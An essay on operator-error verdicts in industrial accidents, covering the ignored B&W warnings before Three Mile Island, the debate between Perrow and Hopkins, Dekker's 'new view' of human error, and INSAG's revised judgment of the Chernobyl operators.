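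Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at B&W, then took up Kelly's concern in much stronger terms. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) told the company's licensing manager, Jim Taylor, that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped the pumps while the circuit held a mixture of water and steam, and that the circuit had kept losing coolant for 20 to 30 minutes while the gauge showed a high level. He thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power with well-used fuel. He attributed the deficiency to his own company, writing that "we have not supplied sufficient information to reactor operators".

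Dunn proposed that operators should be allowed to stop HPI in only two situations:

1. The low-pressure pumps, a separate set that can only inject once the circuit's pressure is low, have been delivering more water than HPI can, and have done so steadily for about ten minutes.
2. The pressure has returned to its normal operating value of 2,200 or 2,250 psi, depending on the plant, and the water leaving the reactor is no hotter than its normal 605 or 630°F.

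This rule would have been easy to apply at Three Mile Island. The pressure was too high for the low-pressure pumps to help, so only the second condition mattered. The temperature, about 550°F, was low enough, but the pressure settled at around 1,015 psi, less than half the required value. Frederick could have read this off two gauges without consulting a steam table, because Dunn's numbers already accounted for the boiling point. Water at 2,200 psi boils at about 650°F, so it is still liquid at 605 or even 630°F.

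A week later, after talking to the service staff, Dunn accepted a different version of the rule, which let operators stop HPI once the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. The water at Three Mile Island was at its boiling point, so under either version the operators would have had to keep HPI running. But the new version would have required them to look up the boiling point in a steam table.

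Dunn copied his first memo to ten people, including Kelly and Bruce Karrasch, the manager of the Plant Integration group. He did not copy the head of training, N. S. Elliott, who had been on the list for Kelly's memo. Nobody at the operating plants received Dunn's memo.

The objection came from Donald Hallman, a manager in the service department. On August 3, 1978, almost six months after Dunn's memo, he wrote to Karrasch that leaving HPI on could fill the whole system with water. He asked whether the pressure might then jump and damage the circuit before the relief valves opened, and what a surge of water would do to the discharge pipe and the drain tank. He explained that because these questions were open, his department had not told customers to change their practice. He added that the existing practice might uncover the core.

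Hallman's questions were reasonable. They properly treated the worry about "going solid" as something for engineers to calculate. But he had described one option that might damage pipes and a tank and another that might damage the core, which was worse. His questions were still unanswered on the morning of the accident, and B&W's customers still had the instruction that risked the core.

Somebody could have answered it. Derivan recalls that in the 1960s, as an instructor at one of the Navy's training reactors, he and his colleagues deliberately filled the system at power to gather data for a procedure. After a week of nervous preparation, the event was "a yawn". This would not have settled Hallman's questions, because a naval reactor is not a commercial one. But under B&W's procedures since the accident, operators who have lost all feedwater are to start HPI and push water out through the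 PORV and the safety valves to cool the core, which is exactly what Hallman was worried about.

Kelly's soft wording might explain why Walters brushed his memo aside, but it cannot explain what happened to the memo from Dunn, who called the issue "a very serious matter" and set out the rule to adopt. B&W's engineers were arguing about the right problem, but nobody was responsible for settling the argument by a set date, and the default until then was to tell the plants nothing.

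### Warnings from outside the company

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company that had ordered B&W reactors, reached a similar conclusion by analyzing very small leaks on paper. He saw that the pressurizer level might rise while the pressure fell, and asked how operators would respond. TVA sent his report to B&W in April 1978. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, B&W took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about the concern, although Davis-Besse had raised a similar concern among its own staff.

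At the NRC, Thomas Novak, who headed a branch that reviewed reactor systems, circulated a note in January 1978 that a member of his staff, Sanford Israel, had drafted. It pointed out that the pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak and that they might turn off the pumps too soon. The note went to Novak's own reviewers. The NRC did not send the warning to the plants. (It was probably not wholly independent of Michelson's, since Michelson also advised the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and one of its members had been raising the same problem with the NRC's staff.)

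The NRC's Midwest regional office had noticed the override. Derivan says the office was unhappy with the utility's report on Davis-Besse because it did not call shutting off HPI an operator error. The report's main author had been in the control room, had the same training, and sincerely thought the action was correct. Both sides would have done better to ask why a trained crew believed this. Other plants needed to hear about it if the crew had made an error, and even more urgently if the crew had followed their training correctly.

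James Creswell, an inspector in the same office, spent more than a year pressing his superiors about several events at Davis-Besse. He eventually bypassed them and took his concerns to two NRC commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

The President's Commission counted nine earlier occasions on which PORVs had stuck open at B&W plants. B&W did not tell its customers about these failures or stress them in its training, so operators had little reason to think of a stuck PORV as a common way to lose coolant. NRC rules required formal quality assurance only for equipment classified as "safety-related", which the PORV was not. Met Ed did no more than the rules required, so it did not systematically report and track faults in this sort of equipment.

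An assumption about operators may also have made these warnings hard to fit into safety analyses. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, told the Commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving him out of an analysis seemed cautious. It is cautious if an operator can only help. Suppose an analyst calculates that the pumps will keep the core covered without any action by an operator. The real plant is safer than the calculation if an operator might start another pump, but less safe if an operator might turn one off, and the calculation will not show this. The warnings of 1977 and 1978 were all about operators turning pumps off.

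### The lack of "closure"

The President's Commission called the general problem a lack of "closure". People in the industry and at the NRC often raised important safety issues, and sometimes studied them in some depth, but left them unresolved, and the lessons did not reach those who most needed them. The Commission found this pattern in the B&W memos, the NRC's internal warnings about small leaks, and questions that NRC staff raised during licensing and then dropped.

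The warnings failed to reach the operators for two different reasons. Hallman's questions to Karrasch were never resolved. Novak's note is closer to a failure of communication, because his branch had useful information but shared it only internally. Fixing one failure would not have fixed the other. If a B&W committee had answered Hallman in a week, it would have achieved little unless someone sent the answer to the operators, and a mailing list that reached every control room would have been useless while B&W had not decided what to tell them.

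A large engineering company like B&W produces so many memos that after an accident somebody will find one that looks prophetic, so it is easy to judge the company unfairly. Dunn's memo is harder to dismiss than most. Before the accident, he described the mistaken action, the misleading gauge and the conditions under which the core would be at risk, and he ranked the problem as very serious. Engineers at TVA and the NRC reached similar conclusions, which makes his memo even harder to treat as a lucky guess.

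The Commission said that Dunn's warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident. "Could" seems the right word, because Met Ed had already misread one B&W analysis of small leaks and might have misread a letter too. Still, Dunn's first rule was short and used numbers that every operator could see. B&W also changed the training quickly once it wanted to. Derivan says that less than a month after the accident, the company had adjusted its simulator so that the pressurizer level moved in the right direction when the water boiled. The adjustment was crude, since the simulator still could not calculate the flow of mixed steam and water, but B&W could have made it a year earlier.

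This history supports the critics of operator-error verdicts, though not all of their theories. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later cited it against Perrow, arguing that the accident was foreseeable because several engineers had described it in advance.

### Two crews and one error

Derivan has made the fullest case that the training caused the override, in an essay published about 35 years later. He has a personal stake in the question, because his own crew made the same mistake and he says that the NRC's Special Inquiry Group named him in its report and accused him of operator error. He says he has no reason to be anything but objective, because his event turned out well, but the accusation might still have influenced his account.

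Derivan argues that B&W taught operators a rule for water leaks as though it covered every leak. When a pipe full of water breaks, the water level and pressure both fall. A recovering level then means that the system is refilling, so stopping HPI is sensible. B&W had not understood that a steam leak at the top of the pressurizer behaves differently. According to Derivan, a candidate who did not control HPI in the prescribed way would fail B&W's certification exam. An operator who took the right action for Three Mile Island could therefore have failed the exam for doing so in the simulator.

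The documents support most of this, but his account of B&W's ignorance needs qualifying. By February 1978, a year before the accident, at least one manager, Dunn, knew that a boiling system could lose coolant while still showing a high level. From then on, the company's main problem was that the people who knew this could not get the instructions changed.

Derivan's claim that the official inquiries deliberately protected B&W is weaker. He believes the investigators saw the true cause and left it out, partly because a lawsuit was coming between B&W and General Public Utilities, Met Ed's parent company, and partly because they feared the question of what else B&W had got wrong. (The suit came to trial in 1982, and the companies settled in 1983 before the court ruled on liability.) He offers no document to show this. He also says that the President's Commission listed operator error as a fundamental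 cause, which it expressly declined to do. The Commission added that the lack of understanding behind the operators' actions existed within the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. He fairly complains that the Commission did not spell out the physics of a steam leak among its main causes, but it did not clear B&W of blame.

Derivan counts about a dozen operators at two plants who did the same thing and thought it was right, so the cutback is very unlikely to have been due to some peculiarity of Frederick's. This doesn't by itself show that the training was to blame, because the two crews had other things in common, including the design of the plant and the ordinary human tendency to trust a familiar gauge. Walters's reply is the evidence that points to training in particular.

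In 1974 a PORV stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, which had a reactor from a different supplier. The operators identified the fault in about three minutes. Their control room had an indicator that showed the valve's actual position. One case is weak evidence, and it concerns the search for the leak more than the decision to cut back HPI. But identifying the fault took twenty minutes at Davis-Besse and over two hours at Three Mile Island, which is roughly the pattern one would expect if the instruments mattered a great deal.

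The gap between twenty minutes and two hours is harder to explain by design or training, which the two American crews largely shared. Derivan mostly credits his circumstances. His crew had a slow period that gave him time to think, while the operators at Three Mile Island seem from their timeline to have faced a steady run of problems. He stood back from the panels to keep an overview, and his boss helped the crew by taking over one of them. It was also his first emergency shutdown at a commercial plant, so he had only his training to rely on, and he became suspicious when the plant departed from it. Zewe's experience, by contrast, gave him a harmless explanation for the hot discharge pipe.

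Having fewer alarms does not seem to have been the reason. Derivan remembers about 300 of the control room's 800 alarms flashing within five minutes, so his crew had at least as many to deal with as the crew in Pennsylvania.

Better judgment probably played a part as well. Derivan kept questioning a contradiction that the Three Mile Island crew explained away, and staying back from the panels was a good decision. But he had more time and more help, and nobody can say how he would have done without them. Davis-Besse does show that the training did not make the right diagnosis impossible. The training is a much better excuse for the first few minutes at Three Mile Island, when both crews did the same thing, than for the two hours that followed.

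## Perrow, the "new view" and their critics

Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the Three Mile Island accident for the President's Commission, but he did not share its hope that better training, equipment and management would prevent the next one. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that no crew could have understood the plant in time or been prepared for what happened, because the danger lay in the way the plant's parts affected one another. He called this a "normal accident". His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) extended the argument to ships, aircraft and chemical plants.

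Perrow called an accident "normal" if it was inherent in the system, however rarely it happened. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote in a passage from the book collected in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022).

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. The first, interactive complexity, is the tendency of its parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned, or that somebody planned but operators rarely see. One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi because some charts showed it in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran through a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had meant to connect the cargo to the engines,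 and the crew could not have known that a slight bump had done so. They fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

Linear interactions, the opposite of complex ones, are those people expect or can plainly see. If a crane drops its load on a boiler, the operator knows at once what happened and why. Perrow added that most interactions in every system are linear, and that systems differ only in how many complex ones they have.

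Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly. Operators cannot delay the process or change the order of its steps, there is only one way to get the result, and there are few spare people or supplies. Any backup has to be in place already, because operators will have little chance to improvise one.

A system can have one property without the other. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry, Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but linear. When part of it fails, people may be unable to stop the collapse, but they understand it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its decisions have many unexpected effects, but someone can usually find another teacher or delay the decision. In a nuclear plant, which Perrow thought was both very complex and very tightly coupled, operators may have to act before they know what is happening.

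They then act on a guess. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, an operator tentatively picks the most likely explanation, and the first few results agree with it. He forgets that it was tentative, so when later readings contradict it, he finds them mysterious instead of questioning his guess.

### How well the theory fits Three Mile Island

Perrow counted four failures at the start of the accident: the loss of feedwater, the closed valves in the emergency feedwater lines, the stuck PORV and the light that wrongly suggested it had closed. Three of them had happened before, and he thought operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced the rising pressurizer level. This is a good example of a complex interaction, because the gauge was working but a fault in a valve had changed what a correct reading meant.

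Perrow cited the steam generators in B&W's design as evidence of tight coupling because they could boil dry in two or three minutes. By his figures, operators of some other firms' reactors had 15 or 30 minutes before that happened.

Perrow concluded that the cutback of high-pressure injection (HPI) was a "retrospective" error, one that became an error only once people knew the outcome. The operators had to decide about HPI before they could know what sort of leak they had, and a B&W engineer who testified to the Commission agreed. Perrow also noticed that the count of errors is lopsided because nobody investigates when an operator departs from the manual and it works. The operator gets no credit, and the manual stays as it is. Perrow's verdict in the book was "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations*.

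He had some official support. The Essex Corporation, consultants who studied the control room for the NRC, attributed the human errors to inadequate equipment design, presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, rather than to deficiencies in the operators. But all of these could be improved, so the finding does not show that the accident was unavoidable.

Perrow's argument from complexity fits the accident better than his argument from coupling. He defined a tightly coupled system partly as one in which people cannot isolate a failed part, but the operators could have isolated the failed part from the control room at any time in the roughly two hours before the core was uncovered.

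He might answer that two hours are no use to people who don't know they need them. That is true, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that the accident was incomprehensible, and Derivan had understood a very similar one after about twenty minutes. Perrow himself credited the "insight of a fresh arrival" with saving the rest of the core at Three Mile Island.

Perrow's account also has a logical difficulty. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay about aviation, points out that complexity and coupling are states, and that a state does not produce an event unless another event sets it off. TMI-2 was just as complex on the days when nothing happened. So "the system caused the accident" cannot mean that the operators' action was unnecessary to it. That claim, like the operator-error verdict, ranks one necessary condition above the others, and Perrow has to justify his ranking just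 as the NRC's inspectors have to justify theirs.

### Hopkins's objection

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, rejects Perrow's best example. He argues that management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident, and that technology did not make it inevitable. The obvious evidence is the missed warnings, above all Bert Dunn's memo at B&W.

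Perrow had already tried to answer this in 1981. He said that investigators will always find a warning after an accident, because large organizations are full of them. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the agency had no reasonable way to analyze them. Bruce Karrasch, the B&W manager who was supposed to settle the question about HPI, told the Commission that communication had not failed and that the matter had simply been a low priority. Perrow agreed, and thought that only hindsight made the priority look wrong. He also did not think that more communication was an obvious cure, because if every plant, laboratory and supplier passed on every problem, they would all receive more messages than they could handle.

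Perrow's argument has considerable merit, but his account of the memos is unreliable. He describes Novak, who worked for the NRC, as a B&W engineer, apparently confusing him with Hallman. He also says that B&W's training department had assured the worried engineers that it taught operators to leave HPI on, but Frank Walters, after talking to the training staff, had written that the Davis-Besse crew were right to turn it off. The second mistake helps Perrow's case. Giving Dunn's memo low priority would have been reasonable if the training had been sound, but it was much harder to excuse once Walters had confirmed that it wasn't.

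Perrow also answered that a memo would have helped the operators only if they had remembered it and known they were in the kind of accident it described. This would be a serious objection to many warnings, but Dunn's rule required operators only to read two gauges, not to diagnose the accident.

His argument about rules in general was stronger. He reported that the instructions issued after the accident favored leaving HPI on, that they proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them a few months later, and that they were then changed back to something closer to the old practice. A simple rule that would probably have prevented the accident in Pennsylvania could still have caused trouble elsewhere.

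### What "inevitable" could mean

By 2001 Perrow had improved his position. He wrote that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. In effect, he conceded most of what Hopkins says about that accident but kept his claim about nuclear plants in general.

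The two claims are compatible. If each reactor has a chance *p* of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one in *n* reactor-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming that the risk is the same every year and that accidents are independent. In an example with invented figures, 100 reactors run for 40 years, or 4,000 reactor-years. If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one accident is about 98%, which most people would call inevitable. If better management reduces *p* to one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 33%. Given unlimited time, an accident becomes almost certain in both cases, but reactors run for a limited time, so the reduction is well worth having.

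The important disagreement, then, is about how far anyone can reduce *p*. Perrow thought not very far, because safety devices add complexity of their own. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25 reactor-years. Because he did not define a near accident, it is hard to say what number of events would have proved his forecast wrong.

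The concession is also a problem for his theory. In the same 2001 article, he wrote that in the "quintessential" system accident nobody, including designers, managers and operators, did anything seriously wrong. By that standard Three Mile Island is a poor example, since Perrow thought the company had been slack. Hopkins seems right about this accident.

But Hopkins's own explanation has a weakness that Perrow identified. When investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and ran safely. Most large companies have managers who leave memos unanswered. Hopkins sees it as a strength that the management theory applies to a wide variety of disasters, but the theory may also fit nearly every company that never had one. To show that bad communication made the difference, someone would have to compare companies that had disasters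 with companies that didn't.

Perrow and Hopkins both clear the operators. Hopkins remarks that a wish to take the blame off front-line staff lies behind Perrow's theory, and that the management explanation does this equally well. A critic of the operator-error verdict therefore doesn't need to accept that disasters are inevitable. The choice between Perrow and Hopkins matters much more for the remedy than for the question of blame. Perrow's theory implies that some technologies are too dangerous to keep, while Hopkins's explanation calls for better management, such as answering Hallman's letter.

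### Which systems, and which accidents

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), object to how Perrow classified industries. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put mining and most manufacturing among the safer systems, though mining has always been dangerous. They also think he should not have classified whole industries, because engineers can build loosely or tightly coupled versions of the same system. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept the aircraft far apart.

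The comparison of accident rates is not quite fair to Perrow. He distinguished system accidents, which arise from unforeseen interactions, from the much more common accidents in which a component fails. He said that mining accidents were mostly of the common kind, so a high death rate in mines doesn't contradict him. The criticism of his categories is more serious, because he partly conceded it. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he said that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly from how often it had system accidents, and that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity". If he did, the chart cannot also be evidence that complexity causes such accidents.

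Another objection, made by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, is that Perrow was too pessimistic about remedies because the only engineering solution he considered was redundancy, meaning extra backups. They agree that backups can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that need not be connected, or simplify the system. They can also limit the harm from accidents they did not foresee. Lifeboats, for example, can save people even if nobody predicted how the ship would sink. Perrow (1999) came some way towards this view in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, accepting that difficult structural changes, such as splitting a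 system into units with monitored links between them, can make it less vulnerable.

One part of Perrow's theory survives these objections and applies directly to overrides. Tightly coupled systems need decisions made centrally and in advance, because there is no time to consult anyone, while complex systems need decisions made by the people on the spot, because only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both at once. An automatic safety system carries out a decision made in advance, and giving operators authority to override it leaves the decision to them. The NRC chose advance decisions when it ordered operators never to override, then had to modify the order.

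The theory is much less useful as a general defense of operators, because it covers so few cases. Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow himself did not regard Chernobyl, Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as true system accidents. He said that all of them were clearly avoidable and that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each.

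### The new view

Any defense of the operators in those other accidents must not depend on the system being incomprehensible. The "new view" of human error can provide such a defense because it applies to any system, including a simple one like the fuel depot.

In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker, a human factors researcher, contrasts the "new view" of error with an "old view" in which the system is basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to it. On the old view, managers improve safety by selecting people better, writing more procedures, automating more, and training and disciplining the staff. On the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. The system isn't inherently safe, so people have to create safety while they pursue several goals at once, and their errors are systematically connected to their tools, tasks and surroundings.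 Dekker traces the idea to Fitts and Jones's work on cockpits in the 1940s, and takes the contrast between error as cause and error as symptom from *Behind Human Error* (1994), by David Woods, Richard Cook and two colleagues.

The central principle is local rationality. Dekker says that people do "reasonable, or locally rational" things given their tools, knowledge, goals, pressures and limited resources. An investigator should therefore start from the error and ask what the person could see, what he was trying to do and why the action seemed right to him. It isn't enough to write down "complacency" or "loss of situation awareness". Dekker regards these as new names for human error, which investigators use to judge a person for missing something they now know was important. The NRC staff used a similar label when they complained that the Three Mile Island operators paid "undue attention"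 to overfilling. The complaint is accurate, but it leaves out the reason for that attention, which lies in the operators' training.

Dekker's own main example is the ValuJet airliner that crashed after leaving Miami in 1996, killing 110 people, when oxygen generators caught fire in its hold. Mechanics working for a contractor, SabreTech, had not fitted the generators with safety caps, and prosecutors brought charges. Dekker quotes the journalist William Langewiesche on the mechanics' instructions. They were removing "expired" generators, and their work card told them to cap any that had not been "expended". Many of the expired generators had not been expended. Many of the staff were native Spanish speakers, and no caps were available in Miami.

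The new view also applies when nothing goes wrong. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) counts people's training and knowledge, along with backup equipment, among the layers of defense that normally keep a dangerous system out of trouble. Derivan's insight at Davis-Besse was a defense in this sense. The same crew had turned off the pumps twenty minutes earlier, so keeping operators away from the controls would have prevented both the mistake and the rescue.

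### Three related models

Three other researchers share the new view's interest in the blunt end, but they give the operator different roles.

James Reason sees the operator as the last person in a sequence that began long before. The operator still commits an error, and Reason includes it in his scheme, but the latent conditions that make the error dangerous were already there.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in how ordinary practice changes. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and as long as nothing bad happens, both pressures move the work closer to the limit of what is safe. In this model, the operator is one of many people who adapt sensibly to local pressures while nobody tracks the combined effect. The model describes rather well how a hot discharge pipe came to seem normal at Three Mile Island, but not the HPI cutback,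 which followed directly from the operators' training.

Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson (2004) argues that models of accidents as chains of events work well for simple systems and broken parts, but less well for the systems engineers have built since the Second World War. In her model, operators, automatic devices, managers and regulators are all controllers. Each acts on an internal picture of what it controls, and loses control if that picture is wrong. The PORV light gave Frederick and his colleagues false feedback about the valve, and B&W and the NRC had a false picture of what operators would do with HPI. Such an accident can happen without any part breaking down, so the model is useful where a safety system and a crew both work as intended and still conflict.

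### Can "it made sense at the time" be false?

Critics often complain that no evidence could count against the new view, because an investigator can always find some combination of beliefs and goals that makes an operator's actions look sensible. Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what the new view is meant to claim.

It could mean only that people's deliberate actions make sense to them. This is nearly always true, because few people intend to cause an accident. It isn't true of slips, such as hitting the wrong button. It is an excellent instruction to investigators because it stops them from settling for "carelessness" as an explanation. But it cannot support a conclusion about any particular accident, because it applies to all of them equally.

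A stronger version holds that the operator's situation explains the action, so that most competent people in the same position would have done the same. This claim can be false, and it can be checked, for example by comparison with the Davis-Besse crew. That comparison supports the claim for the HPI cutback, but less clearly for the two hours that followed.

Dekker makes this sort of check harder than it needs to be. He calls it "entirely arbitrary and ultimately meaningless" to label actions as errors and count them in a database. He has good reasons to distrust such databases, which tend to leave out the circumstances of each action. But he also claims that errors are systematically connected to people's tools, and nobody can show that from a single case. The new view would lose its best evidence if its proponents stopped counting errors. Fitts and Jones could blame the cockpit because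 many pilots had confused the same two handles, which they could know only by putting those mistakes in one category.

Perrow's theory has the same problem. "Normal" does not refer to how often accidents happen, so a long run without one does not refute the theory, and an accident found to have an ordinary cause no longer counts as a normal accident. A defender can therefore save either theory from any single case. The parts worth keeping are those that make predictions, for example that a second crew will repeat the mistake or that the mistakes will stop when the gauge changes.

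### Negligence

Dekker treats two different standards as one when he writes "reasonable, or locally rational". In the second version of the depot example, the driver never looks at the sight glasses and overrides the protection because he wants to go home. He is locally rational, because the override serves his goal. He is not reasonable, because he risks other people's safety to save himself a few minutes. The driver who checked a stained glass and followed a bad manual was both. If local rationality excused the careful driver, it would also excuse the careless one, so it cannot excuse either of them.

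The new view therefore has no account of negligence, but it doesn't rule negligence out. A court or an employer still has to ask whether the person took reasonable care, and a new-view investigation will help to answer that by showing what he knew and what he had to work with. Sometimes the answer will be no. The lack of caps in Miami explains why the SabreTech mechanics didn't fit any, but not why nobody stopped the canisters from leaving without them. Dekker would presumably answer that the mechanics worked in a world of "boss-men and sudden firings", where speaking up was risky. That is a valid excuse for a junior mechanic and a weaker one for his foreman, but it doesn't excuse the boss who did the firing.

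Dekker goes further and says that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive, because people who fear punishment keep bad news to themselves. Aviation's experience with voluntary reports suggests that fear of the regulator does keep people quiet, but that learning and punishing can coexist if people trust the limits on punishment. According to Perrow's book, the Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a supposedly non-punitive program in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers would not support it. In 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing map, and it emerged that United's pilots had known of the hazard through their own airline's program. The government tried again in 1975 with NASA in charge and a promise of immunity "except in extreme cases", and the new system was soon receiving over 4,000 reports a year.

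### Whether the blame moves to managers

If operators did what made sense to them, suspicion naturally shifts to the people who trained them and bought their instruments. Hopkins accepts this, at least as an explanation, but Dekker objects. He criticizes methods of classifying errors that lead investigators up the organization only to find "the next responsible" person, such as a supervisor who should have noticed that a pilot was dangerous. He thinks this repeats the old view at a higher level.

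Consistency supports his view. Karrasch had other urgent work, much of it required by new NRC standards, and Hallman had sensible technical questions that nobody had answered. Their conduct made as much sense to them as Frederick's did to him. An investigator who applies local rationality to the operators but not to the managers has only moved the blame from one group to the other. But if he applies it to everyone, including the commissioners of the NRC, he may find no one answerable for the disaster.

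The solution is to judge people by the opportunities they had instead of their rank. Frederick had four and a half minutes, a misleading gauge and an instruction that steered him toward the wrong action. B&W's managers had thirteen months, Dunn's analysis in plain English, and the authority to write to their customers. It would be fair to expect more of them than of Frederick even if they had been the operators and he had been the manager.

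## Chernobyl: how an official verdict on the operators was revised

On April 26, 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), judged the reactor's operators twice. Its first report, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, followed a meeting in Vienna at which Soviet scientists blamed the accident on a series of violations by the plant's staff. Its second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, withdrew several of the charges and shifted much of the responsibility to the reactor's designers.

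### How the reactor could run away

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. The fuel sat in about 1,660 vertical tubes that ran through a stack of graphite, and water boiled as it flowed up the tubes. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, while the water absorbed some of them. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons than liquid water, so when more water boiled, the power tended to rise, which made more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids" and say that a reactor that behaves this way has a positive void coefficient.

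The size of the effect matters because power can multiply within seconds if reactivity, the tendency of the chain reaction to grow, rises above a threshold called β. This threshold equals the small share of neutrons that appear only after a delay. The reaction normally needs these neutrons to grow, which keeps changes in power slow enough to control. The RBMK's designers had calculated that if the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to about 2β and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Later calculations put the rise at about 5β, with no shutdown.

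The operators controlled the power with 211 rods that absorbed neutrons. The "operating reactivity margin" was the absorption provided by the rods in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. The rules called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26 and had to shut down the reactor at 15. A low margin made the void coefficient larger. It also meant that most of the rods were near the top of their travel and would take longer to have any effect in an emergency.

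A worse fault was that lowering most of the rods from their fully withdrawn position first added reactivity at the bottom of the core. These rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. The rods moved at about 0.4 meters per second, so pushing the water out took about three seconds and inserting a rod completely took 18.

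How much this mattered depended on the margin. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods strongly reduced reactivity. With 15 rods, it removed less than β in the first six seconds, and with seven rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### The test

The staff wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could generate enough electricity, as it slowed down, to run the cooling pumps briefly during a power failure. The plant should have settled this before the reactor went into service in December 1983, but earlier attempts had failed.

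The operators began to lower the power early on April 25. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10. At 00:28, while the crew was switching between automatic control systems, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts (MW) of heat to about 30. Full power was 3,200 MW. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, as it does after power is reduced. The crew withdrew more control rods to compensate and raised the power to 200 MW by about 1:00, although the test program called for at least 700.

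The test began at 1:23:04, when the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. For the next 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that required anyone to act. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, signals indicated that the power was too high and rising too fast, and within another six seconds a signal indicated that a fuel tube had burst. Steam lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and destroyed the core. Investigators later calculated from data recorded just over a minute before the shutdown that the margin had been eight rods.

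### The charges, one by one

The table compares INSAG's two verdicts on five of the acts for which the operators were blamed.

| Act | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992: a violation? | INSAG-7, 1992: did it affect the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the emergency cooling system | A violation of procedures | No. The chief engineer could authorize it, and did. | No, but leaving it off for some 11 hours at half power showed a poor attitude to safety. |
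| Blocking the automatic shutdown that followed the loss of both turbines | The operators disabled a protection that would have saved the reactor. | No. Normal procedures required it at low power. | Probably not. The shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| Changing the steam-drum protection | The operators disabled it. | Only technically. They left a trip at the wrong setting, but the protection still worked. | No |
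| Running below 700 MW | Forbidden by normal safety procedures | No. There was no such rule, though there should have been. It did depart from the test program. | Yes. The reactor was highly unstable when the test began. |
| Letting the reactivity margin fall too low | A violation | Yes | Yes, and for more serious reasons than INSAG had understood in 1986. |

The most damaging charge against the operators had been that they blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. In 1986 INSAG wrote that this shutdown "would have saved the reactor". But it would have inserted the same faulty rods 36 seconds earlier, into a core in much the same condition. If INSAG's later view is right, blocking the shutdown may have delayed the explosion by about half a minute.

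The charge about the steam drums, which separated steam from water, seems to have combined two different protections. One stopped the turbine if steam pressure in the drums fell too low. The operators lowered its setting, as the rules allowed. The other shut down the reactor if the water level in the drums fell too far. The operators should have raised that shutdown level from 1,100 millimeters below normal to 600, but they didn't. The distinction comes from a Soviet commission whose report INSAG published as an annex, and even INSAG-7 is not entirely clear about it.

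That commission also disagreed with INSAG about the emergency cooling system. The commission relied on a plant procedure that required the system to be ready whenever the cooling circuit was above 100°C, while INSAG relied on another that let the chief engineer switch off its automatic start. Both thought the system would have made no difference, since no signal to start it ever came.

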